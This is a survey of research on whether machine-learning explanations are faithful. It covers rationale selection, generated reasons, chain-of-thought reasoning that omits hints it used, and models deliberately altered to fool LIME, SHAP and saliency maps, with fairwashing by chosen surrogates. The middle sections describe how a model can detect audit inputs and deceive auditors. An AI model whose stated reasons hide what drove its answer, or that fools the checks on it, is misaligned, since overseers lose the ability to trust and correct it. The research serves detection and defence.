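The reviewers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. In 994 reviews, people had also marked which sentences were about which aspect. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a linear classifier. Each method selected about 13% or 14% of the text.

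These figures measure plausibility, or agreement with people. Beers that look good also tend to smell good, so praise for the smell helps predict the rating for appearance. A selector that picked such praise could be perfectly faithful and still score lower. Lei and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training on reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tried to measure faithfulness separately. Their benchmark brought together seven collections of texts, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. For a model that gives its chosen answer a probability *p*, they defined:

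comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a review a 95% chance of being negative. The chance falls to 40% when the words "a waste of time" are removed, and to 90% when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

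The words picked out by LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness than those picked out by attention on all seven datasets. Attention agreed better with the human markings on five of them, so ranking the methods by plausibility there would have favoured the less faithful one. However, as with occlusion tests on images, a model may be reacting only to how unusual the altered text is.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to models like Lei's, which they considered faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected words. However, the selector reads the whole review and trains together with the predictor, so the two could develop a code in which the selector picks a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. The predictor would have used the comma, but a reader could not learn from it what was good about the film. Training the selector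 separately on evidence that people have marked leaves less room for a code, but it can reduce accuracy. On film reviews, a pipeline of this kind had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for a version of Lei's model and 0.97 for a model that used the whole text.

Some reasons are also missing from the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but that reason is not in the sentence.

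### Training models to write reasons

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues wanted an image classifier to justify its answers in sentences. They distinguished introspection, which describes how a model reached its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output. They aimed only for justification, which they thought was more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

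The dataset contained 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences that people had written for another project. The sentences described the birds without explaining why they belonged to a species. A network received the image features and the classifier's predicted species and learned to write similar sentences. Training also rewarded it when another network could identify the species from the sentence alone. Two experienced bird watchers ranked its sentences against those of four simpler versions for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78 out of 5, but the others were close, at 2.92 to 3.22.

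A further experiment showed how much the sentences depended on the species name. When the researchers gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head. Those are a painted bunting's colours and were not in the photograph.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected sentences that people had written specifically as reasons. Each reason explained why one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" implies "A man is touching a truck". More than 6,000 paid workers saw the pairs with the correct labels, highlighted the important words and wrote explanations for about 570,000 pairs. The researchers checked 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of just under 10%.

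They also trained a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on words such as "sleeping", which often appears in contradictions, but it got only about 7 of 100 explanations right. A correct explanation is therefore better evidence that a model has used both sentences than a correct label is, but it is not evidence of what determined the label.

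*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a similar set of human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their quality was much lower. For example, Narang and colleagues found that the explanation for a question whose answer was "cooties" read "american horror comedy film directed".

Narang and colleagues built their own system, WT5, without any special design. They trained a language model with about 11 billion parameters to write a label followed by a reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Five raters saw each input with its label and reason and judged whether the reason supported the label.

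| Task | Model's reasons accepted | Human reasons accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 90% | 78% |
| Everyday questions (CoS-E) | 30% | 16% |
| Film reviews (extracted phrases) | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about a passage (extracted phrases) | 50% | 51% |

WT5 matched the human explanations more closely than the earlier e-SNLI models did, even when it was trained with labels for all the sentence pairs but explanations for only 100 of them. It apparently needed few examples to generate suitable explanations, probably because it had already learned from ordinary text how people justify things.

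### Frogger and "AI rationalization"

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) generated explanations for moves in the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. A truthful explanation from a program that learns to play might be only that a move had the highest expected reward, which means little to most people. Ehsan and colleagues instead wanted the program to give the reason a human player would give for the same move. They called this AI rationalization and said openly that the reasons need not accurately reflect how the program decided.

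The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played a game, then wrote a grammar that could produce similar sentences for any position. They trained a translation network to turn game positions and moves into these sentences. Its output matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with at most 20% for always choosing the most common rule. In a separate experiment, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. They preferred the robot that gave reasons over the one that only announced its moves and the one that displayed numbers.

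The group later replaced the grammar with real speech. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) paused the game after each move so that 60 players could explain the move aloud, and collected more than 2,000 explanations. They dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses. One version of their network took only a 7 × 7 window around the frog as input, and another took the whole board.

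People preferred the sentences from the whole-board version. Of 63 who chose between the two, 48 said its sentences gave them more confidence in the player. But the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well from a limited window of the board. If such a program made the moves, the whole-board version could cite logs outside that window as reasons for them.

The ratings are even weaker evidence of faithfulness than this suggests, because human players, not a program, chose the moves in these studies. Participants rated how well each sentence helped them "understand why the agent behaved as it did". The results show that people found the sentences sensible as reasons for the moves, but not that the sentences described a program's decisions.

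### What the training rewards

Most of these systems learned to write in basically the same way. Training increased the sum

Σ log *P*(next word of the human's reason | earlier words, the input and sometimes the label)

over all the examples. Nothing in this sum refers to how the model reached its answer. Suppose one bank's model approves loans by income and another's by postcode. Both banks train their models to write reasons by copying the same loan officers. If an officer once explained an approval with "This applicant has a steady income", training pushes both models towards that sentence. For the second model it is false, but writing the truth would make the cost higher.

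The extra reward in the bird system doesn't ensure that the written reasons are the real ones, since a sentence can identify a species without describing what the classifier used. Human ratings don't ensure it either, because WT5's raters could not see how the model had chosen its label. Narang and colleagues accepted that WT5 might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, and called their method only a "surface-level improvement of interpretability".

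### Predicting first or explaining first

One possible remedy is to make the model write its reason before it answers. Camburu and colleagues tried both orders. In the predict-first model, a classifier chose the label and another part of the network wrote a reason for it. In the explain-first model, one network wrote a reason from the two input sentences, and a separate network chose the label from that reason alone.

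| Model | Correct labels | Correct reasons, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Predict first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Besides changing the order, Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-first model's settings for accurate labels and the explain-first models' settings for good text. WT5 also predicts first, and raters accepted 90% of its reasons, so a model can write good reasons without explaining first.

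In a predict-first model, the label is fixed before the model writes its reason, so the reason cannot have caused the label. The reason might still correctly describe what did, but nothing in the design ensures this.

The explain-first model guarantees that the label depends on the written explanation, because the second network receives nothing else. Camburu and colleagues thought this gave better grounds to trust that a correct label came from the right reasons. However, it does not show why the first network produced that explanation. People also explain different labels in different styles, such as "Just because X doesn't mean Y" when neither sentence follows from the other. A network given only the human explanations predicted the right label 97% of the time. The first network could therefore compute a label, encode it in the style of the explanation, and fill in the rest with anything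 plausible.

Rajani and colleagues used a looser explain-first design, in which the answering network saw both the question and the generated reason. On questions with three choices, their system got 64.7% right, about 10 points more than the previous best. On a harder version with five choices, it got 55.7%, slightly less than a model without reasons, which got 56.7%.

The answering network's choices depended on the reasons some of the time. When the researchers replaced 50 of the reasons with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. But the network did not always follow the reason it was given. For a question about the main purpose of having a bath, it did not choose "cleanness", even though the generated reason was that "the only purpose of having a bath is to clean yourself". If the answering network can see the question, generating the reason first lets the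 reason affect the answer but does not guarantee that it will.

### Contradictory reasons from one model

Judging one reason at a time can miss a model that contradicts itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explain-first model with attention. They made contrary versions of each reason the model gave, for example by deleting "not" or by changing "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" to "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to work backwards, then proposed a new second sentence that might lead the model to give the contrary reason. They ran the original model on the new pair to check whether it gave that reason.

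In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model correctly labeled it as following from the first and generated the reason "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the model labeled it a contradiction and generated the reason "Snowboarding is not done outside."

From 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new inputs realistic. That suggests about 443 distinct, realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The true number could be higher, because the program counted only reasons that exactly matched one of its prepared contrary versions. But the researchers found no contradictions when they looked through examples by hand, so an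 ordinary user might rarely see one.

Two contradictory reasons can both be faithful. The model may have relied on opposite claims in the two cases, and the fault would then be in its decisions rather than its reports. That is the more natural reading of the snowboarding case, because the label network had only the false sentence to work from. With a model that predicts before it explains, the same contradiction would not show whether the decision or the report was at fault.

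### Reasons that give away the answer

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) objected to scoring a model's reasons by their resemblance to human ones. They asked instead whether a reason helps an observer predict the model's output. This test alone is too easy to pass, because a reason such as "The answer is backpack" reveals the output without explaining anything. Rajani and colleagues had seen something similar when people who read the generated reasons without the questions picked the model's answer 42% of the time.

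Hase and colleagues separated reasons that reveal the model's output by themselves from those that do not. They measured how much the reasons in each group helped an observer predict the output, then averaged the two results with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 reasons reveal the output. In these cases, the observer predicts 48 outputs correctly from the input alone and all 80 with the reason, a gain of 40 percentage points. In the other 20 cases, the observer goes from 12 correct to 11, a loss of 5 points. The overall gain is 31 points, but the adjusted score is (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5.

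The adjustment makes it harder to score well by repeating the answer, and Hase and colleagues could raise the score by training models directly for it. But a false reason can still help an observer, as the income rule helped an observer of the bank model that used only postcodes.

### Whether labels and reasons depend on the same things

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) studies models that produce a label and a reason together. If the reason reflects how the model chose the label, whatever disturbs one should usually disturb the other. The paper tests this by adding random noise to the model's representation of the input and checking whether labels and reasons get worse at about the same noise level. It also uses derivatives to find which input words matter most for the label and which matter most for the reason, then compares the two sets.

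Models built on T5, the language model behind WT5, passed both tests on everyday questions and sentence pairs. This is evidence against the worst possibility, that the reasons such models generate are unrelated to how they choose their labels.

The paper treats association as necessary for faithfulness, but it is not sufficient. If the postcode model learned to write "This applicant has a steady income" for anyone from a rich district, the decision and the sentence would both depend on the postcode, and noise that obscured the postcode would disrupt both. The model would therefore pass the test, although its stated reason was false.

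### The case for rationalization

Ehsan and colleagues argued that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when asked. Listeners still learn something from these answers, so similar answers from machines might also be useful. Machines can produce them quickly and people can understand them without technical knowledge, which could help someone who works alongside a robot. Ehsan and colleagues recommended adding other kinds of explanation when people need a more accurate account.

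The argument is strongest when the user wants to learn about the world. If a program's explanation for labeling a bird a bronzed cowbird is that it has a red eye, a beginner can check the photograph and learn something about cowbirds, regardless of which features the classifier used. The same applies to a Frogger player who wants to know why moving left was sensible.

It is weaker for another use that Ehsan and colleagues proposed, helping people respond when a robot fails. An operator who has to choose between retraining the robot and reporting a bug needs the actual cause. A plausible story about a blocked path could send them to check the path when the camera is broken. Ehsan and colleagues wanted to find out how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people's confidence fell. If people stay confident despite large errors, their confidence is a poor measure of whether the explanations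 are safe to act on.

### Step-by-step reasoning in language models

The explain-first idea returned on a much larger scale with large language models. Users found that models often answered better if they first wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to do this at length. As in Rajani's system, the model still has the question as input and may not depend on what it has written, even though the text looks like a record of how it reached its answer.

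Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning could leave out a decisive influence on its answer. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. This made models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written steps gave other reasons for the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) takes such results to mean that the steps sometimes justify an answer the model had already settled on.

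In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the model had used the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in less than 20% of these cases. The rest of the reasoning may have been genuine, since the hint could have settled the choice between two answers the model was really considering. But readers can't conclude that something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

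Lanham and colleagues had tested the steps more directly in 2023 by changing them. Suppose a model applies the bank's points system and writes "40 points for income, minus 10 for missed payments, makes 30. The cut-off is 35, so refuse." A researcher could cut the text short, replace it with meaningless filler or change 30 to 38. If the model still refuses the loan each time, its answer probably did not depend on the steps. The altered number is the hardest test to interpret, because a model that does use the steps might correct the mistake and still refuse. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the steps without changing their meaning, which should not change the answer.

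*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, published in September 2026, also plants errors and measures their effects, and finds that how much the steps matter depends on how difficult the task is. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes other recent results, including a study in which corrupting a step no longer had any effect after about 70% to 85% of the chain. The model may already have worked out the answer by then, so this isn't necessarily a fault. A more worrying study found that models could retrieve an answer from memory and then write steps to justify it, and that distilled models, which learn by imitating other models, mostly worked this way.

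The results also vary widely between models. In 2026, Young tested 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the score better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

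Training a model to give correct answers does not necessarily make its reasoning steps more faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Earlier systems were rewarded for imitating human reasons, and these models for correct answers. Neither reward depended on whether the text truthfully described how the model reached its answer.

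*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests suit language models' explanations of their own decisions. Many tests assume that similar inputs should lead to similar decisions, but these models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Asking for an explanation may also change a model's answer and how it reaches that answer. That possibility is a good reason to test models with the same prompts people will use, but it does not account for the omitted hints, because the models had used those hints in the same responses that failed to mention them.

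The most favourable recent evidence again comes from tests of prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used one set of models to predict the behaviour of others, with and without the others' explanations. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations reduced wrong predictions by about a third. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

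These results are compatible with how rarely models' explanations mention the hints they used. An explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well enough to improve predictions and still omit what decided a particular case.

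## Models built to deceive explanation methods

Language models can write false reasons without anyone intending to deceive. A company that wants to hide how its model works can also deceive an auditor deliberately, because it controls the model the auditor will examine. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups tested whether someone could alter a model so that a standard explanation method would misrepresent it, even when applied honestly.

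### Different answers for artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a model partly from its outputs on inputs that never occur in use. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give house prices as an example. Larger houses cost more, but SHAP may combine a house's large size with a low price from elsewhere in the data. Few real houses look like that, so a model can learn to recognise such inputs and treat them differently. "Dieselgate" was the scandal over Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

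Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that classified real cases purely by race or gender but classified artificial inputs by a harmless feature. They used the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, crime data from 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 when the model was undisguised. Once the model was disguised, race got 0 and a random, meaningless feature got 0.42.

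The first two columns of figures show how often the feature that really decided the cases lost first place in the explanation.

| Data and deciding feature | Lost first place in LIME | Lost first place in SHAP | Real cases where the model built to fool SHAP kept the biased decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities, share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
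| German loans, gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the biased decision in every real test case. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial, so they did not always make the biased decision.

The attack was also less effective against SHAP when the harmless answers depended on two random features together. Race then dropped from first place in the explanations for only 67% of defendants. The test set contained about 617 people, so race would still have ranked first for about 200 of them, which should be enough to make an auditor suspicious. The models were also crude, basing their real decisions on race or gender alone, so anyone who compared those decisions between groups would have seen the bias without using an explanation method.

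LIME's explanations were correct for the artificial inputs, on which the altered models did use the random feature. The error was to assume that the models treated real people the same way.

### Altered image networks

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagined a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model uses race and hides this from the regulator instead of fixing it. They altered such a network so that race and sex no longer stood out in its explanations, with almost no change in accuracy.

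In their main experiments, they altered three well-known networks trained on ImageNet photographs to try to make saliency maps highlight the border of every picture, wherever the object was. By their own threshold for success, this worked for Grad-CAM on 82% to 97% of 10,000 photographs, depending on the network. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer, the rates were 88%, 83% and 27%. The alterations lowered the accuracy of the networks' first guesses by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points.

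A harder task was to swap the explanations for two objects in the same picture, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine. With LRP, the swap succeeded about 95% of the time on one network and never on another.

Heo and colleagues checked whether one altered network had started using different pixels, which would have made its new map true. They disturbed pixels in the order that each map ranked them. Disturbing the pixels that the original map ranked highest harmed the altered network about as much as the original one, while following the new map's ranking did less harm than choosing pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels, and the new map was false. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so a method can respond to what a network has learned and still be open to this kind of deception.

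### Behaviour that training leaves free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why such alterations are possible, starting with a very simple loan model. Its score is

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. Gender has 90% of the total weight. Now suppose the bank also records taxes, which are always 40% of income. It can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, since this is zero for every real applicant. The formula becomes

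0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but gender now has less than 0.1% of the total weight. An explanation based on derivatives would suggest that the bank scores applicants almost entirely on money.

On a graph of income against taxes, all real applicants lie on one straight line. The training data only show how to score people on that line, so the bank can choose any scores for points off it, such as a high income with no tax. The derivative for income depends on those scores, because it measures how the score changes when income rises and taxes stay the same.

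This loan model is a logistic regression with three weights, not a black box, but a person who took the weights at face value would be misled too. Someone who knew the tax rule could replace taxes with 0.4 × income and recover the original formula, but such relationships are much harder to find among thousands of features.

The owner of an image classifier has even more freedom to manipulate its explanations. A small greyscale picture of a garment has 784 pixels, but Anders and colleagues found that about 30 directions of change were enough to reconstruct such pictures well from similar ones. Training determines how the network responds along those directions but leaves its response along most of the others unconstrained. They proved that for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on all the real data but whose derivatives come close to any map the owner chooses. If map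 values are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most *d*/*D*, where *d* is the number of directions in which real data vary and *D* is the number of inputs. For the garment pictures, this limit is 30/784, or about 0.04.

The proof assumes that real data lie exactly on a smooth surface with few dimensions, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the second classifier. In practice, Anders and colleagues came close to building such classifiers. They altered networks that classified digits, garments and small colour photographs so that their saliency maps displayed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

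### What an auditor can conclude

These results show that an explanation alone cannot certify a model whose owner may be dishonest. A bank could pass an inspection that uses LIME, SHAP or saliency maps and still base its decisions on gender. If the bank also chooses the explanation, it may not need to alter the model, because it can look for a surrogate that makes the model seem fair.

Each deception required a deliberate change that an honest developer has no reason to make, so the results do not prove that explanations of honestly built models are wrong. The geometric argument does raise a milder doubt about these models, because training also leaves their behaviour away from the data undetermined. Anders and colleagues think this is why plain derivative maps look noisy. Checking whether a particular honestly built model has a faithful explanation requires separate tests, like those for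 accidental instability. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, for example, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) found unstable or uninformative explanations of highly accurate models, though they used only 253 records.

Günther and colleagues argue that better explanation methods alone would not solve the problem, because an explanation of a single prediction is too limited for analysing an arbitrarily complex model. An auditor would also need to know something about the model, such as how simple or stable it is.

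### Smoothing and projection for image explanations

An outsider can also deceive an explanation method by altering the image instead of the model, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Ghorbani and colleagues had already disrupted saliency maps with tiny changes to photographs, but Dombrowski and colleagues could choose how the new map looked. They gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the network's classification never changed.

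Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to curvature. All the images that receive a certain score form a surface, and the derivatives of the score at each image are perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the derivatives in a new direction. They proved that, for smooth networks, the change in a derivative map scaled to length 1 is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface.

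Sharp bends arise because most image networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The slope of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. For the explanation only, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the smoother function

(1/β) log(1 + e^(β*x*)).

With β = 1, the slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 as *x* goes from −0.1 to 0.1. Lowering β brought back the original maps for every method tested, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate directly. But a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that classified the image.

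Averaging maps, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect, and some evidence suggests it also helps against altered models. When Heo and colleagues tried to fool SmoothGrad, they had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in the network's top-five accuracy, which measures how often the correct answer is among its top five guesses. A regulator who checked accuracy would probably notice a drop that large.

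Anders and colleagues used their argument to propose a defence, which keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along the real data. In the loan example, this removes the part of the weights that points away from the line of real incomes and taxes. Both formulas then give weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so gender again has 88% of the total. On images, the corrected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike. Even when the researchers trained networks to manipulate the corrected maps, these were considerably more robust than uncorrected ones. However, the defence requires an estimate of the directions in which real data vary. For the small colour photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues expected it to be difficult and to require a lot of computation for collections such as ImageNet.

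### More realistic inputs for LIME and SHAP

The obvious defence for LIME and SHAP is to make their artificial inputs look more like real cases. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) was an early attempt. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja later tried three programs that learn the patterns in the training data and generate new cases from them. They made the test realistic by letting the dishonest owner use the same programs.

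Two of the three generators made LIME considerably harder to fool on the COMPAS and German loan data, but not on the communities data. Many features in that dataset are population shares that must add up to 100%, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspected that the altered model had learned this constraint but the generators had not. The third generator made LIME easier to fool. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values but fills in features with values from existing records, was fairly robust without any changes.

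The defence's new inputs changed LIME's explanations considerably even for models that nobody had altered, but hardly changed SHAP's. The generators need suitable data, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja wanted the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) tried to detect the deception. Their program compares the model's answer to each input with its answers to the most similar real cases. If the answers match much less closely for artificial inputs than for real ones, the model may be treating the two differently. They tested this on Slack and colleagues' three datasets, with five altered and three unaltered models for each explanation method.

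| Method | Suspicion score, unaltered models | Suspicion score, altered models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A suitable threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but for LIME it has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor with a new model would not know in advance where to set it. The margin for SHAP is wider, though eight models is a small sample.

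Carmichael and Scheirer could also repair explanations by discarding the artificial inputs that drew suspicious answers and generating others. They measured the correlation between each explanation's ranking of the features and the features the model really used. For SHAP on the German loan data, the correlation was 0.24 for the unaltered model and 0.12 for the altered one. The repair raised the altered model's correlation to 0.27.

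*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reported that counterfactual explanations are vulnerable too. *SHLIME* (2025) returned to Slack and colleagues' COMPAS test and proposed another defence for LIME and SHAP. Günther and colleagues' 2026 literature review still lists manipulation by dishonest providers among the known weaknesses of these explanations, and adds that auditing them afterwards is hard.

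## Fairwashing: fair-looking explanations of unfair models

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated that a company that chooses its own explanation can make an unfair model look fair without changing it. The company can fit many surrogate models that imitate the original well, then show an auditor one that looks fair. The paper called this fairwashing, meaning the promotion of a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Choosing a surrogate is easier than altering the model to fool an explanation method, which takes skill and can reduce the model's accuracy.

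They imagined a group of customers who complain that a company treated them unfairly and demand to know how it reached its decisions. Since European rules did not specify what made an explanation valid, the company could pick whichever explanation suited it.

### Why high fidelity gives no protection

Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap in favourable decisions between two groups:

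|*P*(approved | group A) − *P*(approved | group B)|

This is a rough measure, since the groups may also differ in income or debts. But a surrogate with a smaller gap than the model's misrepresents the model, whatever caused the gap.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The model approves 300 people in group A (60%) and 235 in group B (47%), so its unfairness, the gap between the two rates, is 0.13. A surrogate makes the same decisions except that it approves 65 more people in group B. It approves 300 people in each group, so it has no gap, but it still agrees with the model on 935 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 93.5%.

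The gap is easier to hide when the disadvantaged group is smaller. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to group B and the approval rates were unchanged, changing 13 decisions would close the gap and leave fidelity at 98.7%. A real surrogate is more constrained, because a short rule list cannot change individual decisions independently.

### Results for groups and single complainants

Aïvodji and colleagues trained random forests on two datasets and searched for rule lists to explain the forests. The first dataset, Adult Income, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The second was ProPublica's data on reoffending in Florida. From the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

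| | Adult Income (gender) | ProPublica (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance of gender or race in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance of gender or race in the rule list | Last | 13th |

The last two rows come from FairML, an auditing program that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. An auditor who ran it on the rule list would have found little sign of bias.

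The Adult Income result is more worrying because the flaw in the ProPublica explanation would be easier to notice. The ProPublica rule list gave the wrong decision for about a quarter of the people whose decisions it was meant to explain, and many of them could see the mismatch because they would know their own results.

A company that answers complaints one at a time has an easier task, because the surrogate only has to match the model's decision for one person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the income data and 285 black defendants, all of whom had received unfavourable predictions. They measured unfairness among the people most similar to each complainant. With the most weight on fairness, they found a surrogate for every woman that showed no unfairness, and one for every defendant that showed at most half the model's unfairness.

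However, the test was very easy to pass, because the rule "refuse everyone" matches any single refusal and treats both groups alike. The result is better evidence that a single matching decision proves little than that the search is powerful.

Counterfactual explanations allow a similar choice. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), when several are available, it is often possible to select one that avoids a sensitive feature.

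### New people and updated models

An explanation tailored to one group of complainants might fail for other people, and auditors could then expose it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on the income and Florida data, a Portuguese bank's marketing data and Taiwanese credit-card records. They used four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness.

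Logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 96% on the marketing data, 92% on the income data, 90% on the credit-card data and 81% on the Florida data. The credit-card result means little, since the models being explained had gaps of at most 0.04.

The surrogates did about as well on people whose data the company had not used to build them. An auditor who brought in a second group of complainants would therefore catch only the minority of cases in which fidelity fell sharply. The company could also reuse the explanation to justify later decisions.

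In many cases the explanations also matched models they were not built to explain. For example, a logistic regression built to explain a neural network on the income data matched it 95% of the time, and matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. This is not very surprising, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same decisions. The logistic regression also only had to be slightly fairer than the network. Fairness was measured by the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions for people who really had low incomes. The network's gap was about 0.06, and the logistic regression's could be up to 0.05.

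Since fidelity revealed so little, the researchers suggested looking at the range of unfairness among surrogates with a given fidelity. If every surrogate that agrees with the model 95% of the time is about as unfair as the model, the company cannot hide much by choosing among them. Fairwashing was easier on the income data than on the Florida data because the range was wider. An auditor who knew the range would know how much unfairness the company could hide, but not whether it had hidden any.

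### Detecting a false explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compared the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. They proved that no one can catch the lie from a single explanation. For any refusal, the company can invent a fair model that would also have refused this person, and explain that model instead. Such models are easy to find because, for any given person, half of all possible fair models would refuse them.

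Exposing a model that hides discrimination behind false explanations requires finding two people who are alike in every legitimate respect but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find by training 30 small neural networks on German credit records. They replaced applicants' employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status with those of other applicants. Changing all of these altered 4.25% of the decisions, while changing only sex and personal status altered 0.27%.

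They calculated that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding discrimination. The average rates alone imply lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700, but these are still far more than one applicant could manage. The company could also block anyone who sends too many queries. The test is essentially the same as the paired applications a bank could use to check itself, and it finds discrimination in the decisions without using the explanations.

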